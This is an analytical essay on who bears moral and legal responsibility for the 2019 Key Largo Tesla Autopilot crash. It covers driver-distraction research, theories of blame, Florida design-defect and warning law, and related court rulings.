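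That is weak evidence of a benefit and weak evidence against harm. The records do not show whether the feature was on at the time of a crash, and most drivers use it only occasionally. If driving with it on were more dangerous, the effect could easily be hidden by the many more miles driven with it off. Researchers also cannot rely on police reports for the missing detail about distraction. In August 2026, IIHS reported that police usually fail to note when a driver was using a phone.

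Tesla's best point in the Key Largo case was that people without driver assistance also get distracted. In the Volvo study, drivers steering and braking for themselves spent 10 to 19 per cent of their time on other activities. Alan Moore, one of the victims' two experts, accepted that other drivers run the stop sign on Card Sound Road without Autopilot. The other, Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, held that drivers using Autopilot look away and reach for dropped items more often than drivers without such features. By Tesla's account of her testimony, which the court summarised, she conceded that no specific study supported this view. She also accepted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

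The concession is valid but narrow. Drivers in the Volvo study spent between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent of driving time reaching for a phone, so a trial with 29 drivers could hardly have detected a difference. The absence of such a study is weak evidence about whether the effect exists. There is better evidence for the broader claim that experienced users do more things other than driving when the feature is on.

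McGee's 23 strikeouts are weaker evidence than they seem that Autopilot made him more distracted. He used it for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time, and a car can issue strikeouts only while Autopilot is on, so nobody has an equivalent count of his lapses when he was steering himself. The judge nevertheless thought an expert could reasonably infer that McGee was more distracted with Autopilot, since without it he would have had to steer more or risk leaving the lane. This reasoning is persuasive for long lapses, but less persuasive for a few seconds spent reaching for a phone, which a driver on a straight road might risk in any car.

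Some evidence even suggests that these features can help people notice more. In a small study that IIHS published in 2021, drivers travelled along a highway and later said whether they had seen a large pink teddy bear on the back of another car. Those who were already used to a Level 2 feature and had it on were the most likely to remember the bear. Loveday (2021) noted in *Level 2 Systems Like Tesla Autopilot May Increase Driver Awareness* that this differed sharply from the usual warnings about complacency. Drivers who have less steering to do may look around more, though possibly only when they know that researchers are watching them.

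### The moral crumple zone

If supervision is so hard, blaming the supervisor may be a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known version of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had only limited control over what happened, and so protect the system and the company behind it.

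One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, suddenly flying by hand with unreliable readings, put the aircraft into a stall. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish did not deny those mistakes, but pointed out that years of automated flight had given the pilots little practice at flying by hand.

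The parallel with Level 2 driving is close in some ways. The carmaker decides what drivers must do, how much warning they get and what the car will do if they fail. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) argues that this makes drivers vulnerable, because they carry legal and moral responsibility without the training or information they need to supervise well. The paper draws on 103 interviews with Tesla users by Sina Nordhoff and colleagues, who found that some drivers misunderstood the hands-on-wheel check while others deliberately got round it.

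A driver who defeats a safeguard on purpose should be judged differently from one who misreads an unclear message. The first knows that he is refusing to do his part, while the second may not realise that he is neglecting it. Mukherjee and colleagues are right that design made both kinds of misuse easier, but treating both as products of the system would excuse too much.

McGee does not fit the idea of a crumple zone well. Unlike the Air France crew, he had the simple task of stopping at a junction he knew, with a pedal he had used all his life. He could also have switched Autopilot off, and the car had repeatedly warned him that he was not paying enough attention. Riad's case fits better in one respect, since prosecutors charged him and nobody at Tesla. But Elish's concept cannot be used to decide whether he deserved the conviction, because deciding that the wrong person was blamed requires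 an independent view of what that person could have done.

The concept is most useful for directing attention to the people who design the driver's role and the choices they have. For example, some Level 2 systems let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the feature off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of such cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free at moments most people would find unnerving. The survey did not observe how they drove. Still, if a maker can make supervision easier at reasonable cost and does not, a driver's lapse is partly the maker's doing. This does not settle whether poor driver monitoring also makes a car legally defective.

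### Responsibility gaps and many hands

While Elish worried about the wrong person being blamed, some philosophers have worried that it might be right to blame nobody. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that its maker could not predict and its user cannot control. If so, Matthias argued, neither can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

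Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons that might commit a war crime. He argued that the programmers could not have foreseen the particular decision, the commanding officer did not control it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because war is only permissible if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

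Level 2 features fit this argument poorly. The car does not learn new behaviour as it drives. Tesla uses data from its customers' cars to improve Autopilot, as Musk has acknowledged, but the company decides which version to release. Engineers may be unable to predict every output of the software and still know that it struggles with certain things, such as stationary vehicles when the car is moving fast. Ford chose the speed above which its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. When a foreseeable kind of failure kills someone, a person or a company usually had the chance to prevent it.

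Unlike Sparrow's weapon, a Level 2 car is designed to have a human supervisor. The more serious worry is that the driver cannot do that job well. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for real control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. An untrained driver may not meet the second condition, while an engineer who knows the feature's weaknesses and approves its release anyway may meet it. On this account, there need not be a responsibility gap, but the responsible person may not be the driver.

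That person can be hard to identify inside a large company. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a result when many people contribute to an organisation's decisions. One team trains the software to recognise vehicles, another sets the timing of the reminders, and a manager decides which roads the feature will work on. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that the crash would not have happened if the others had acted differently.

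Thompson did not think the problem of many hands excused everyone. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Instead, he proposed asking what each person contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as not knowing and having no reason to know. Someone who raised a danger and lost the argument has a better excuse than someone who never asked. Judging individuals this way requires records of who decided what, which companies do not readily hand over. The problem is therefore often more one of evidence than of principle. Making the company pay compensates the victims without that evidence, but leaves open which individuals are morally responsible.

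### Sharing blame and tracing it to earlier choices

Moral blame does not have to add up to 100%, as a jury's shares of fault do. If two people carelessly leave the same gate open and a horse escapes, each can be fully to blame. Likewise, a driver is no less careless because a company designed the feature badly. In public arguments about these crashes, people often assume otherwise and treat evidence against Tesla as a defence of McGee, or evidence against McGee as a defence of Tesla.

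A driver who could not have reacted in time may still be to blame for how he got into that position. Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have chosen not to drink. Similarly, a Level 2 driver may be unable to respond well because of an earlier decision, such as switching the feature on in an unsuitable place or picking up his phone.

Manuel Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, pointed out that this reasoning works only if the person could reasonably have foreseen where the earlier choice might lead. Most people know what alcohol does to driving, but far fewer know that an hour of smooth lane centring may dull their attention, or that a month of it may make them bolder. The drivers in Victor's experiment had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and more than a quarter of them still crashed. Blaming such a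 driver for trusting the car seems harsh, particularly in the first weeks of using it.

McGee could foresee more, because he could tell from each strikeout that the car had registered him as inattentive. Yet he took only two and a half minutes, on average, to get Autopilot back. He did not need to know any psychology to see that he had a problem with attention. But Tesla's computers recorded the same strikeouts, and its design let him start again each time, so the facts that make him more blameworthy also count against the company.

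### How people divide the blame in practice

Experiments suggest that the public does not draw these distinctions consistently. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might do better.

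In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame drivers less because supervising automation is difficult. Participants understood that automation had made it harder for the driver to prevent the crash, but they still blamed the driver more than the car or its maker. This is close to what Elish predicted, and it suggests that explaining human-factors research to jurors may change their minds less than a victim's lawyer would hope.

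Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) reached a different result in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*. In four experiments with 1,045 participants, people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one. They put more blame on the automation and its creators, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. This was partly because crashes caused by automation provoked stronger negative feelings.

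The findings can be reconciled because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single culprit, while Awad and colleagues found leniency towards machines when both the driver and the machine had made mistakes. Most Level 2 crashes that reach court involve mistakes by both, because a driver who was doing his job would usually have intervened. If the experiments are a good guide, carmakers have an advantage in the cases they are most likely to face.

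Short imaginary stories are a limited guide to how juries assign blame, however. Jurors see the victims' families, listen to experts for days and must agree on a verdict with one another. The Key Largo jury put the larger share of the fault on McGee, as Awad and colleagues would have predicted, but it also held Tesla liable and awarded punitive damages against it. One verdict cannot confirm or refute the pattern found in experiments, and neither an experiment nor a verdict can establish who deserved the blame.

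## When is the feature legally defective?

To show that a feature is legally defective, an injured person must identify a design flaw and show that it helped cause the injury. Evidence that people supervise these features badly is not enough by itself. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled in the Key Largo case that the plaintiffs, Benavides's estate and Angulo, had enough evidence on both points to go before a jury. They alleged that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, judged attention by the force on the steering wheel, and detected obstacles without warning McGee or braking. Tesla's decision to allow Autopilot on Card Sound Road is the hardest to defend, but blocking it there might not have prevented the crash. Automatic braking could well have prevented it, but nobody has identified a car on sale in 2019 that would have braked in those conditions.

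### The elements and the two tests

In a Florida strict liability suit, the claimant must prove that the defendant made the product, that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect proximately caused an injury. The defect must have existed before the product left the maker. Proving a design defect takes expert witnesses, so the case usually ends if the judge excludes them. The claimant need not have bought or used the product, because the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), a case about a pedestrian struck by a road grader.

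American courts use two tests for a defective design. The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarizes the law in its Restatements, which courts often adopt. Under Florida's version, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee.

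The risk-utility test comes from section 2(b) of the institute's later Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). A design fails this test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

The Florida Supreme Court considered both tests in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), a case brought by a man who developed cancer after working around products containing the company's asbestos. It held that a claimant does not have to satisfy the risk-utility test or prove a reasonable alternative design, but may offer such a design as evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida therefore allowed the plaintiffs to rely on either test or both.

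The choice of test matters most to plaintiffs who can't point to a better rival product. Suppose no car sold in 2019 would have braked at night for the side of a Tahoe parked beyond the end of the road. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs would have to describe a design that would have braked, and show that it was feasible at the time and did not create worse dangers. The design need not have been on sale, but proving this without a working example takes a lot of engineering evidence. Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiffs can instead argue about what buyers reasonably expected.

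Some courts distrust the consumer-expectations test for complicated machines. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Autopilot could qualify or not, because most drivers have a view on whether a car should run into a parked vehicle it has detected, but very few know how certain its software should be before it brakes.

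A Florida statute also requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made, not when the injury happened. Tesla (2025), in a motion asking Bloom to overturn the verdict, treated this as a defence that the plaintiffs had failed to defeat, but the statute only requires jurors to "consider" the state of the art. Bloom similarly took the view that following industry standards is evidence that a product is not defective, but that a jury can still find that it is.

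The plaintiffs also argued that mistakes in artificial-intelligence software might count as manufacturing defects. Bloom dismissed that claim because they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the car Tesla had intended to build.

### Use outside the operational design domain

Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, said Card Sound Road was unsuitable for Autosteer because it had sharp curves, cross traffic, cyclists, pedestrians, a toll booth and occasional water over the road. He argued that Tesla could easily have prevented this misuse and chose not to. He did not claim that a car is defective merely because people can misuse it.

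There was good evidence that Tesla could have confined Autopilot to its intended roads, and Tesla's own expert admitted it. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, its curvature and its speed limit, and the software already had a state in which Autosteer was unavailable. Tesla also did not leave every decision about using these features to the driver, since the car would not engage Autosteer or cruise control if a door was open, a seat belt was unfastened or the headlights were off. The 45 mph cap on McGee's cruise control was the most damaging evidence against Tesla. It shows that the software had enough information about the road to limit his speed there, but still allowed Autosteer to run.

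General Motors had shown that a stricter limit was feasible. Its Super Cruise system, sold on Cadillacs, worked only on controlled-access highways, a restriction known as geofencing. In 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

But the plaintiffs made geofencing sound more common than it was. Their lawyers gave Cadillac and General Motors as separate examples, although Cadillac is a General Motors brand. Mary Cummings, their other expert, also cited Ford's BlueCruise, which Ford launched only in 2021. By Tesla's count, more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019, and the Cadillac CT6 was the only one with geofencing.

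Tesla also argued that the Cadillac was a different kind of product, because General Motors invited drivers to take their hands off the wheel and so had to choose the roads carefully, while Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. SAE guidance let the driver of a Level 2 car decide when to use the feature. Tesla added that its system followed lane markings with cameras instead of relying on maps, and that geofencing would have kept a safety feature from drivers who used it well and reduced the data Tesla collected to improve it.

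The hands-free distinction is fair and explains why General Motors needed a geofence, but it doesn't show that Tesla could safely do without one. The argument about maps is weaker, given the 45 mph cap. The data would have benefited Tesla and its future customers, while people standing beside Card Sound Road bore the risk of collecting it.

Bloom let both experts testify that this was a defect. She held that the jury could hear the comparison between hands-free and hands-on systems, and that the difference between them affected only how much weight the jury should give it. She also accepted Moore's point that a user's discretion cannot always be the only safeguard.

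### Driver monitoring by steering-wheel force

Cummings relied on NTSB findings that steering-wheel force was a "poor surrogate means" of judging whether a driver was engaged. She said a camera monitoring the driver's face would have worked better. Tesla answered that only four cars had such cameras at the time, and that checking for hands on the wheel was the best practice for a system that required them there. Tesla also said the car had detected McGee's hands for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, so a quicker reminder to hold the wheel would have made no difference.

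Bloom thought this last fact helped the plaintiffs. McGee was holding the wheel but paying no attention to the road, which was exactly the failure Cummings had described. His case is very strong evidence that the sensor was a poor measure of attention. It is less clear that a camera would have prevented the crash. Even Ford's later camera system waits five seconds before its first alert, and McGee may not have been reaching for his phone much longer than that.

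Moore focused on the penalty. After a strikeout, McGee lost Autopilot for only a few minutes. Moore argued that if each strikeout had suspended it for a week, McGee would either have driven more carefully to keep the feature or not have had it that evening. He supported this with what he called an empirical study, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study, but she admitted the opinion because an engineer may rely on experience and Tesla had since introduced a one-week suspension.

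Tesla objected that suspensions earlier in the year would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available on the day of the crash. Bloom called this persuasive, but held that it affected the weight of Moore's evidence, not its admissibility. The objection is weaker than it looks, because McGee had already had a strikeout on that drive. If he had behaved the same way under the stricter rule, either an earlier suspension would still have been running or that strikeout would have started a new one. In both cases Autopilot would have been off when he reached the junction.

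Moore's argument has a different gap. To avoid suspension, McGee might have learned only to satisfy the sensor, like the drivers in the IIHS study of new Tesla users. He was already holding the wheel when he hit the Tahoe. The penalty and the sensor therefore have to be judged together, because a harsh penalty may not make drivers very attentive if the sensor measures attention poorly.

### Detection without warning or braking

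The plaintiffs believe a car has plainly failed if it detects a parked vehicle and drives into it without sounding a warning. Cummings cited Tesla's public statements to argue that an ordinary buyer would have expected the car to stop, as McGee did.

The car probably had time to stop. It detected the stop sign from about 200 feet away, and the Tahoe stood roughly 140 feet beyond the sign, going by the positions Tesla's expert used to recreate the scene. That left about 340 feet, or 3.7 seconds at 62 mph. A modern car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about half that distance. An audible warning at that point would have been less certain to work than automatic braking, because McGee would have had to look up, understand the danger and brake.

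Tesla first answered with evidence at trial that the detections came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to gather data for future features and could neither steer nor brake. Tesla also said that in 2019 collision warnings and emergency braking responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. NHTSA tested them that way too. Braking for objects outside the lane would have made false braking more likely, and the same danger led Ford to limit its cruise control. Frequent false warnings also teach drivers to ignore real ones.

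That is a serious engineering reason, and Tesla said the plaintiffs' experts never contradicted it. It is a better argument against braking for every roadside object than against sounding a chime when the road is about to end. Still, the plaintiffs would have needed to show that 2019 technology could reliably distinguish those situations, and Cummings left that question to Tesla's engineers.

Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested a Mercedes-Benz S560, a Subaru Legacy and a Volvo S60 to see whether rival cars would have done better. Bloom excluded his daylight tests, in which the cars approached the back of a dummy vehicle at 25 mph, because they had no bearing on a high-speed approach to the side of a car at night. She admitted two sets of night-time tests. In one, a driver headed for the side of a target at about 60 mph and steered away at the last moment. In the other, a robot drove towards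 a black Tahoe placed behind copies of the junction's road signs and flashing red light. Tesla concluded that no 2019 car could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed.

The tests support Tesla, but they covered only three models, and Harrington left the cars' driver-assistance features off throughout. Tesla argued that this was appropriate because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot was still on. The difference could matter because Musk had said in 2016 that Tesla's automatic braking probably worked better with Autopilot engaged. Bloom left the jury to decide which version matched the crash.

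Bloom also rejected Tesla's argument that the claim failed because Moore could not name a car that would have stopped. *Aubin* did not require him to name one. Moore had conceded that the Tahoe's angle, the lighting, the visual clutter and the car's speed were probably why the systems did not respond. Bloom did not think this damaged Moore's opinion, because he was arguing that a design that did nothing in those conditions was defective.

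The choice of test may have decided whether the braking theory reached the jury. Under the risk-utility test alone, the theory would have been vulnerable, because the plaintiffs had no developed alternative to weigh against the danger of false braking. The consumer-expectations test gave them a way around that problem, but Tesla could still argue that no ordinary driver expects a car to stop while he is pressing the accelerator. That remains Tesla's best argument on braking, although McGee had pressed the pedal only lightly while the car kept steering, so a jury could reasonably think he had not taken over completely.

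### Foreseeable misuse

McGee's misuse of Autopilot does not automatically protect Tesla, because a product must be reasonably safe in the uses its maker can foresee as well as those it recommends. But a manufacturer is not liable for every accident involving its products. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* described the underlying problem as the old product liability question of how far a company must go to make its products foolproof.

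Tesla cited two Florida appeals, *DZE Corp. v. Vickers* (2020) and *Grieco v. Daiho Sangyo* (2022), in which the courts sided with the makers of misused products. In both cases, a driver had crashed after getting high on the product, which was synthetic cannabis in one and a dust-removing spray in the other. McGee, by contrast, was using Autopilot to help him drive, which is what Tesla sold it for. Tesla also had good reason to expect this kind of misuse. The NTSB had warned the company about disengaged drivers and unsuitable roads, and the software recorded each of McGee's strikeouts. Tesla had also fitted a device to catch inattentive drivers, so it evidently expected some drivers to be inattentive.

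In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal warned that this reasoning punishes innovation. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed geofencing, driver-facing cameras and braking for obstacles outside the lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. The groups argued that Tesla might therefore have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance at all.

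That is partly true, but it is an ordinary consequence of selling a product with its own risks. Only companies that make table saws need to fit blade guards. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop watching the road, and a company that creates a danger can fairly be expected to control it.

The groups' argument about hindsight is stronger. Driver-facing cameras are now common, so jurors in 2025 might have found it hard to see a 2019 car without one as normal. The state-of-the-art statute is meant to correct for this, although telling people to ignore what they know does not always work.

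The innovation argument also depends on how much safety the feature provides. Crash data on comparable features show little clear benefit beyond that of emergency braking, although Tesla and its supporters said Autopilot enhanced safety and might save many lives. Tesla's manual described traffic-aware cruise control as designed for "driving comfort and convenience" and warned that it was not a collision-avoidance system. Comfort counts as a benefit under the risk-utility test, but it justifies less danger to other people than a proven reduction in deaths would.

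### Why McGee's negligence did not end the case

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole proximate cause of the crash because he had driven through the junction dozens of times and admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Moore accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds.

Bloom agreed that McGee had been negligent but disagreed that this ended the inquiry. She cited *Ruiz v. Tenet Hialeah Healthsystem* (2018), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a proximate cause must be a substantial cause but need not be the only one or the main one. McGee's failure to watch the road was a substantial cause, and Autopilot's design could be another if it had encouraged that failure.

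The plaintiffs argued that McGee's conduct would free Tesla of liability only if it had been highly unusual, extraordinary or bizarre. Dropping a phone and reaching for it is none of those things. Tesla's argument that people have always driven while distracted makes McGee's lapse look more predictable, which weakens the claim that it was the sole cause. But the argument also helps Tesla on the separate question of whether the crash would have happened without Autopilot, because a driver who gets distracted in any car might have crashed anyway.

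### Would he have looked down anyway?

Causation is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. A substantial cause must normally also be one without which the injury would not have happened, and the plaintiffs had to show that the defect more likely than not met this test. Under *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984), a Florida judge must find for the defendant if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced. Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, and that blocking the feature on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

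According to Marquette Law School, McGee was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight. He could have made that call and dropped the phone in any car. He then reached down to the floor as he neared a junction where he had to stop. Autopilot matters more to this step, because with the car steering he had less reason to look up again quickly.

That makes the plaintiffs' account plausible but not certain. Bloom acknowledged in a footnote that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have left the phone alone. She held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility at this stage, when she had to draw reasonable inferences in their favour. It was enough that a jury could reasonably conclude that he would probably have paid more attention.

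How much this doubt matters depends on the alleged defect. Geofencing and better monitoring could have prevented the crash only by changing what McGee did, so a claim based on either relies on a guess about his behaviour. A claim based on the lack of automatic braking does not, because the car could have stopped while he was still looking at the floor. But it is hard to prove that lacking this feature was a defect in 2019. Tesla's manual and speed cap make it fairly easy to argue that the design was unreasonable without geofencing, but it is much harder to prove that geofencing would have saved Naibel Benavides.

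These differences could affect the appeal because Tesla argued that it was entitled to a new trial if any one of the theories put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence, even if the evidence for another was strong. Bloom upheld the verdict against the company, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The appeal was still before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, when the business groups filed their brief in July 2026.

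### Other courts and earlier cases

Bloom's pre-trial ruling did not establish that Autopilot was defective, and it does not bind other courts. In earlier Autopilot cases, Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to the feature, in which the driver had been drinking, and settled another case just before trial, over the death of a driver who had been playing a game on his phone. Benavides was the first victim in these cases who had not been in the Tesla, as Marquette Law School pointed out, so the jury had no mistake of hers to hold against her.

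A Florida appeals court also accepted much of Tesla's argument about the state of the art in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), which concerned another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. It found that the features met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla could not be liable for omitting technology that it had not advertised and did not exist. But the court was deciding whether the family could seek punitive damages, which require much worse conduct than selling a defective product. A design can fail the consumer-expectations test even if nobody at the company acted recklessly.

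A New York case shows how much less a claimant needs at the outset. On 17 February 2023, Heath Miller's Tesla Model Y collided head-on with a car driven by Peter Smith, killing everyone in both vehicles. Miller's widow sued Tesla, alleging defective design, manufacture and warnings, among other claims. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Miller alone was responsible. His blood alcohol was 0.25 per cent, more than three times the legal limit. An engineer hired by Tesla calculated from surveillance footage that Miller's car was doing at least 99 mph, and Autopilot cannot run above 90 mph.

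If the calculation is right, Tesla has a stronger defence than it had in Key Largo, because a feature that was off cannot have caused the crash by steering badly or making the driver less attentive. But the family's expert, George Meinschein, said that the car in the footage could not have been Miller's because it had rear marker lamps, which a 2023 Model Y does not have.

In *Miller v Averett* (2026), Judge Peter Sweeney of the New York Supreme Court, Kings County, which is a trial court despite its name, refused to dismiss any of the claims. At that stage he had to accept the family's allegations as true unless Tesla's evidence showed beyond significant dispute that they were untrue. He did not decide whether Autopilot was on, whether anything was wrong with it, or whether it contributed to the crash. Bloom had required evidence on each of those points, so her ruling is a much better guide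 to the strength of a case against Tesla.

The family will also face a different test if the case reaches trial. In New York, a claimant alleging defective design in strict liability must show that a safer design was feasible. Consumer expectations still count in a separate claim for breach of implied warranty, as the state's highest court held in *Denny v. Ford Motor Company* (1995). But Tesla says its sales contract excluded such warranties. Miller's widow may therefore need engineering evidence of a kind that the Key Largo plaintiffs did not. Fire destroyed the readable data in the car's event recorder, and when Sweeney ruled, Tesla had not yet handed over any data or video stored by the car's other systems.

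## Can warnings, names and advertising shift responsibility?

Tesla answered much of the Key Largo case by saying it had told McGee what to do. On-screen messages told him to keep his hands on the wheel, and the manual warned that depending on the car to avoid a collision could kill someone. Such warnings shift some responsibility to the driver, because they make it harder for him to say he did not know. But they give the company only limited protection. Under Florida law, a warning has to state the danger and reach the person who needs it, and a company weakens its own warnings when it advertises its cars as nearly autonomous.

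### When a maker must warn

An inadequate warning can make a product defective even if its design is sound. In Florida, the claimant must show that the warning was inadequate and that this proximately caused her injury. She need not be the person the warning was meant for. In *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), a woman sued a paint manufacturer for failing to warn the painters at her workplace that mixing the paint could harm the breathing of people nearby. Benavides and Angulo were in a similar position, and Tesla did not argue before trial that it owed no duty to them as non-customers.

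A maker need not warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. A danger is obvious if a reasonable person would recognise it, and known if the particular user did recognise it. Both exceptions exist because telling people what they already know rarely makes them safer.

An adequate warning is accurate, clear and unambiguous, and strong enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger. It should also state the possible consequences of ignoring it, such as serious injury or death. Juries usually decide whether a warning meets this standard, but a judge can decide if the answer is plain.

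There is an older dispute over whether a good warning can also excuse a poor design. A comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts lets a seller assume that people will read and heed a warning, and treats a product as not defective if it is safe when they do. The Restatement (Third) rejects that view. It generally requires a maker to remove a danger through design when it reasonably can, rather than leave the danger in place and warn about it. The newer rule suits Level 2 features better, because drivers keep looking away from the road after a company has told them not to. Under that rule, the manual's instruction to keep Autosteer off roads like Card Sound Road is a weak defense against the claim that the software should have prevented its use there.

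### Whether the danger was obvious

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because every licensed driver knows that not watching the road is dangerous. After the trial, Tesla described the danger more narrowly, as speeding through a stop sign in the dark while fumbling for a lost phone, which seems about as obvious as a danger can be.

In her pre-trial order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Judge Bloom thought Tesla had described the wrong danger. She asked instead whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obviously dangerous, and held that reasonable people could disagree. She pointed to the feature's name, Musk's claims about it, and a safety report on Tesla's website that purported to show its cars were far safer with Autopilot on. Whether McGee had seen any of this did not matter here, because the test is what would be obvious to the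 average consumer.

The answer depends almost entirely on how one describes the danger, and Bloom's description is the better one. A warning should tell people about the risks a product adds. Drivers dropped phones and missed stop signs before Autopilot, but Autopilot added the risk that a driver would think the car could drive safely while he looked for his phone.

Tesla's fallback argument was that McGee knew the danger. He accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he had to stay in control, and that the car would not stop at signs or in all circumstances. But he also testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but believes his first mate can safely take over. On this view, McGee could have known he was responsible for driving without knowing how badly the car might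 drive.

The distinction is sound, though McGee is not an ideal example of it. A driver who has killed someone has an obvious motive to say he expected the car to stop. And if McGee knew the car would not stop for the stop sign, he also had reason to know it would continue through the junction, whether or not anyone had parked on the far side.

### The messages on the screen

Before using Autosteer for the first time, McGee had to enable it on the touchscreen while parked and accept its limits. The screen displayed an instruction to enable it only if he was willing to watch the road closely and be ready to override it. After that, a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel appeared each time he engaged it.

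Bloom held that these messages were closer to instructions than to warnings because they mentioned no danger. She cited *Brito v. County of Palm Beach* (1998), in which a Florida appeals court had made the same distinction. Tesla objected that the plaintiffs were demanding an additional warning to follow its warnings, and argued that everyone knows ignoring a car's instructions can be fatal.

Tesla has a point, since anyone told to hold the wheel of a moving car can guess why. But the driver can't tell from that message what the car is unable to do. He might think the steering sometimes drifts, and not realize that the car may hit a parked vehicle at full speed without sounding a chime. Tesla could have said so in one short sentence on the same screen, though it is doubtful that McGee would have paid attention to it, given how he treated the alerts he did get.

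The plaintiffs also argued that the alerts were too weak to regain a driver's attention, and that Tesla had not adequately warned that Autopilot was still in beta. Tesla replied that McGee had received one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before impact. But the message about cruise-control braking came 66 seconds before impact, and Bloom's order records no other alert until Autopilot shut itself off. If both accounts are right, most of the alerts came more than a minute before the crash, and probably before McGee dropped his phone.

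### The unread manual

Tesla warned in its manual that cruise control could not detect all objects and might fail to brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on it to avoid a collision could result in serious injury or death. Tesla also told owners not to use Autosteer on city streets or where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. These warnings appeared accurate, clear and unambiguous to Bloom, though she did not decide whether they were adequate.

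McGee had never read the warnings. That would normally defeat the claim, because under *Lopez* an inadequate warning cannot have caused the injury if the person meant to read it never did. But other courts have recognised an exception where the maker is to blame for the failure to read. In *Thomas v. Bombardier Recreational Products* (2010), the maker of a product that carried two riders had put the warning where only the driver could easily see it, and the court left a jury to decide whether this was why the warning went unread.

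Bloom applied the exception because Mary Cummings had testified that the manual, which Tesla supplied only electronically, was hard to access, and that Tesla had no way to ensure that drivers got the information. A jury could therefore find Tesla responsible for McGee's failure to read the manual.

This is probably the weakest part of the ruling on warnings. McGee knew that the car had a manual, and Tesla said he could open it at the touch of a button. Tesla also pointed out after the trial that he had not read the printed manuals for his other cars, so he probably would not have read a paper copy of this one. The plaintiffs have a better argument about where Tesla put the information. Few people read a car manual from cover to cover. Tesla briefly had the driver's attention each time he engaged Autosteer, but it gave him only an instruction then and put the reason for it in the manual.

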